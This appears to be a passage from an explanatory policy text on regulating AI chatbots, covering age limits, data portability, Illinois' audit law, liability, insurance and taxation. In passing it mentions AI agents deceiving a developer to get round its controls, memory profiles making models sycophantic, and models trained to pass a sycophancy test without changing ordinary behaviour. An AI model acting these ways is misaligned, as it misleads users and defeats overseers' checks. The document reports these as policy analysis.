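A company that still served American teenagers couldn't escape the limits by moving abroad, but it might escape them by not knowing its users' ages. The limits apply only when the company knows, or should have realized from the circumstances, that a user is a minor. A company whose AI remembers its users would find it harder to claim ignorance, because a record full of homework and school timetables reveals roughly how old someone is. Checking everyone's age, however, requires the company to collect more personal data.

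ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) proposes a "child flag" that would signal to a chatbot that its user is a child, without requiring the company to collect more information. It also favours parental controls, because families differ in what they want and what their children need. Parental controls suit harms to the child using the chatbot, but they do less about pressure from other families, such as the pressure on the parents who bought AI for their own child but would have preferred a ban for everyone.

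### The right to move and delete a record

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the European Union can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them and, in many circumstances, have it deleted. They can also get the data they provided in a format that another company's software can read. The law applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so a developer can't avoid it by moving its headquarters.

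This right to move data, known as portability, is narrower than the right to a copy. According to guidance from EU regulators, it covers what people provide but not what the company infers from it. A user could move their chats about investing, but not necessarily the chatbot's conclusion that they are a nervous investor. They could still request a copy of that conclusion and paste it into a rival chatbot.

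Three American campaign groups have drafted a model law with a similar right. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) would let users download their own chat logs at any time. The January 2026 version would also stop companies from using chats to choose advertisements, or from profiling users' personalities beyond what a request requires. Chatbots could mostly keep their ordinary memory of earlier chats, because the bill lets them draw on what users have typed. Its privacy section lets companies keep chat logs for up to ten years and gives users no right to delete them sooner.

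Easier switching limits how much a company can exploit its customers. In the earlier example, the company could charge $4 a month more than an equally good rival because customers would have to spend $60 to rebuild their record elsewhere. If portability reduced that cost to $6, a customer paying even 50 cents a month extra could switch and recover the cost in a year. Users who never switched would benefit too, because the company would know they could leave.

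But moving a record usually creates a second copy. The GDPR doesn't require the old company to delete its data just because the user has taken a copy elsewhere. If someone leaves a full record with three chatbot companies, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 5.9 per cent (1 − 0.98³).

The man who asked for advice about his sister's drinking would also copy her secret to each new company. The GDPR gives her rights over data about her, but she can't ask a company to delete a note she doesn't know exists. The companies' import tools could reduce both problems by offering to delete the old record after a transfer and by leaving out notes about other people unless the user selects them.

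### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois instead imposes the same duties on all the largest developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 7 July 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

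From 2028, these developers will have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they are complying with the law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes independent verification as the main advance on earlier laws, such as those in California and New York, which generally rely on developers' own assessments and disclosures.

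A legal requirement that applies to every developer reduces the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Suppose an audit costs $20 million and takes the safety team a month. A developer that orders one voluntarily gives its rivals an advantage, but if every developer has to be audited, none falls behind by doing so.

Audits can also make promises easier to believe. In the earlier example, Anthropic's four careful rivals had only a 41 per cent chance of all convincing it that they were careful. If audits raised each rival's chance from 80 to 95 per cent, the combined chance would rise to 81 per cent (0.95⁴).

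However, the law doesn't say how careful a developer has to be. Each developer writes its own plan, and a modest plan is easier to follow. A developer that breaks an ambitious promise can be fined for conduct that is legal for a rival that promised less. Developers can also change their plans if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. So even under this law, Anthropic could have withdrawn its pledge to pause, provided the new policy still covered everything the law requires.

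In the earlier two-firm game with a shared loss of 15, a fine for shipping would have to exceed 5 to make holding back worthwhile if the rival also held back, and exceed 20 to make it the better choice whatever the rival did. The fines in Illinois are small for a large company. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $3 million in about half an hour. If the law changes such a company's behaviour, it will probably be because executives fear a bad audit report more than the fine.

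The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and the auditor may want to keep a valuable client. Developers can also remove trade secrets and security information from the published report, so the public may learn that a company departed from its plan but not exactly how.

A developer that wants to operate in Illinois can't avoid the law by moving out of the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough to form a national standard in practice, since developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else. Counting affiliates' revenue also stops a large company from avoiding the duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But a reckless newcomer with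 revenue below $500 million escapes the audit, however dangerous its model, which is a serious gap if the least careful developer determines the risk.

Another weakness is that a developer can release several new models in a year, so an annual audit may cover more than one generation at once. The law partly makes up for this by requiring faster reports. Developers have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the largest must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. But the definition of an incident is narrow. For example, OpenAI might not have had to report July's attack on Hugging Face unless someone had been injured, the damage had been enormous, or the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that greatly increased the danger.

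The law requires plans and reports rather than banning particular features, so users should lose little. The federal law Amodei wants would go further and let a regulator block a dangerous model.

### Suing for harm

Courts can make a company pay for harm after it happens, without lawmakers having to predict which feature will cause it. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Winters and colleagues propose strict liability for injuries that a chatbot causes its users. Users would no longer have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury.

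Their clause covers injuries to users, so other victims would have to rely on other laws. A state can sometimes act on their behalf. PYMNTS reports that Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging in part that a gunman had asked ChatGPT for advice before a shooting at Florida State University. The allegation is unproven, but informing users better wouldn't prevent this kind of harm.

Liability works badly when a large harm consists of many small ones. If a chatbot's bad advice costs each of 100 million people $3, the total is $300 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $3. A class action can combine the claims, though people who received different advice may struggle to show they suffered the same wrong.

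Doubt about the cause can let a company avoid paying even when statistics show that its product did harm. Suppose one kind of breakdown normally affects 100 in every million people, and a chatbot raises the figure to 130. The chatbot caused 30 of the 130 breakdowns, but nobody can tell which ones. The chance that it caused any given victim's breakdown is only 23 per cent, so a court that requires proof that the chatbot was more likely than not the cause will reject all 130 claims. If the chatbot raised the figure to 250, the chance would be 60 per cent. All 250 victims could then win, and the company would pay for 100 breakdowns it didn't cause.

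Nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone, and even survivable losses can be too large for any company to pay. If a developer worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion in damage, it can pay at most a tenth of it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of this, and a precaution costing $50 billion would remove the danger. The precaution would spare society $100 billion in expected losses, but it would save the developer's shareholders only $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit won't persuade them to pay for it.

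Liability can also lead developers to remove features that do more good than harm. For example, a chatbot that talks with desperate people might prevent 30 deaths a year and contribute to 10. Its developer may have to compensate the families of the 10, but earns nothing for preventing the 30 deaths. The developer might sensibly end all such conversations, even though more people would then die. A negligence rule reduces this problem because a developer that took reasonable care is not liable, but courts then have to decide what reasonable care means for a new technology.

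A developer with customers and assets where the victims live can't easily avoid liability by moving. It can benefit more easily from delay, because the people who made a decision may have sold their shares by the time a court rules on it.

### Insurance

Insurance can make developers pay now for harm they might cause years later. If a law required developers to carry $10 billion of cover, and an insurer put the yearly chance of a full payout at 1 per cent, the annual premium would be at least $100 million. A developer that halved the risk could save $50 million a year, so it would have a reason to improve its safeguards before anyone was hurt.

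Insurers can match premiums to risk for house fires because they have records of many fires, and few houses burn on the same day. They have no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once. An insurer that can't estimate the risk may refuse to cover it or charge every developer the same high premium, which doesn't reward careful developers.

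Compulsory insurance would still leave most of a $10 trillion loss unpaid. Insurance therefore suits medium-sized accidents better than the catastrophes that worry the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*. Developers would pay the premiums and probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

### What could a tax measure?

A Pigouvian tax charges for a harmful activity in advance, at a rate equal to the harm it does to others. In the earlier example of the million users, adopting a feature was worth 10 to most people and cost society 15. A tax of 15 would deter those people, but someone who gained 40 would still be 25 better off after paying it, a gain that a ban would prevent. The tax also doesn't require a lawsuit, so it can cover harms too small or uncertain for a court.

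Faivre and Cen (2026) explain in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that such a tax needs a base, an activity that the government can measure and the taxpayer can reduce. They compare several bases and how companies could avoid the tax under each one.

| What the government taxes | What the tax reaches | What it misses | How a company might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI services, by amount of text or price | Customers' use | Much of the training of new models | Run its own model instead of buying access |
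| Purchases of computing power | Training and use | Computing in the company's own data centres | Build a data centre |
| Electricity and water at data centres | All computing there | Whether the computing did good or harm | Move to a state or country with lower taxes |
| Unusually high profits | The gains of the most successful companies | Which activities caused harm | Report the profits elsewhere |

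The electricity tax is the easiest to connect to a harm, because utilities already measure consumption and large data centres can raise their neighbours' bills. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Ohio requires large data centres to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, so that other customers don't have to pay for unused equipment.

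A tax on memory would be much harder to design. If a government charged for each note a chatbot stored about a user, the tax would be the same for a note about the user's diet as for one about a sister's drinking, and the company could lower its bill by combining ten notes into one or searching old chats instead. Faivre and Cen also argue that some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be unsuitable for taxation in principle, because a tax implies that a company may do the harm if it pays.

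A government that taxed catastrophic risk could measure computing power, but it would still have to guess the harm. The right tax on a training run that adds a 0.001 per cent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is $100 million, but if the added chance is 1 per cent, the right tax is $100 billion. A tax on all computing would also make safety research more expensive. Exempting that research would give companies a reason to relabel other work as safety research, the same weakness that critics found in Anthropic's 14-day wait.

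Who ends up paying a tax depends on the market. A company can pass the tax on through higher prices, and smaller firms that build on its models may have little choice but to pay them. If the use itself is harmful, the tax can still help, because higher prices discourage use. But they could be hard on poorer users, who would give up useful services first.

A tax can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change what companies do, because it raises money. Faivre and Cen point out that fees from tobacco companies help pay for tobacco regulation in the US. Illinois will similarly charge large AI developers for the cost of administering its law. A government could also use such money to hire the auditors itself. In the US, a tax can also be easier to pass than most regulation, because the Senate can pass major tax legislation with a simple majority.

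### The case for waiting

All of these measures can do harm if lawmakers act before they understand the problem. Suppose a feature is worth $5 a month to each of 100 million users. Delaying it by two years would cost them $12 billion. If the feature has a 10 per cent chance of causing $80 billion in damage that the delay would prevent, the expected saving is $8 billion, which is less than the delay costs. At 20 per cent, the expected saving is $16 billion, and the delay is worthwhile. For most chatbot features, nobody can yet say which probability is closer to the truth.

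Early rules may also target the wrong thing. Memory profiles made some models more sycophantic but had no significant effect on GPT 5.1. A ban on such profiles would have removed the benefits of personalization even from models where the profiles did no detectable harm. A limit on sycophancy would target the problem more directly, though companies might train their models to pass the official test without making them less sycophantic in ordinary use.

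Faivre and Cen warn that taxes could slow investment and innovation, or drive them abroad. They also expect well-funded AI companies to lobby for exemptions that shift costs to smaller firms. A threshold like the one in Illinois exempts most small firms, but audit costs burden a company most when it has just passed $500 million in revenue. This gives growing firms a reason to stay just below the threshold.

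Waiting also carries risks, because a feature is harder to restrict once people and companies depend on it. Lawmakers can reduce the harm from a mistake in either direction by giving a rule an expiry date and funding research in the meantime. Markey's bill includes $50 million a year from 2027 to 2030 for research that would include chatbots' effects on minors.
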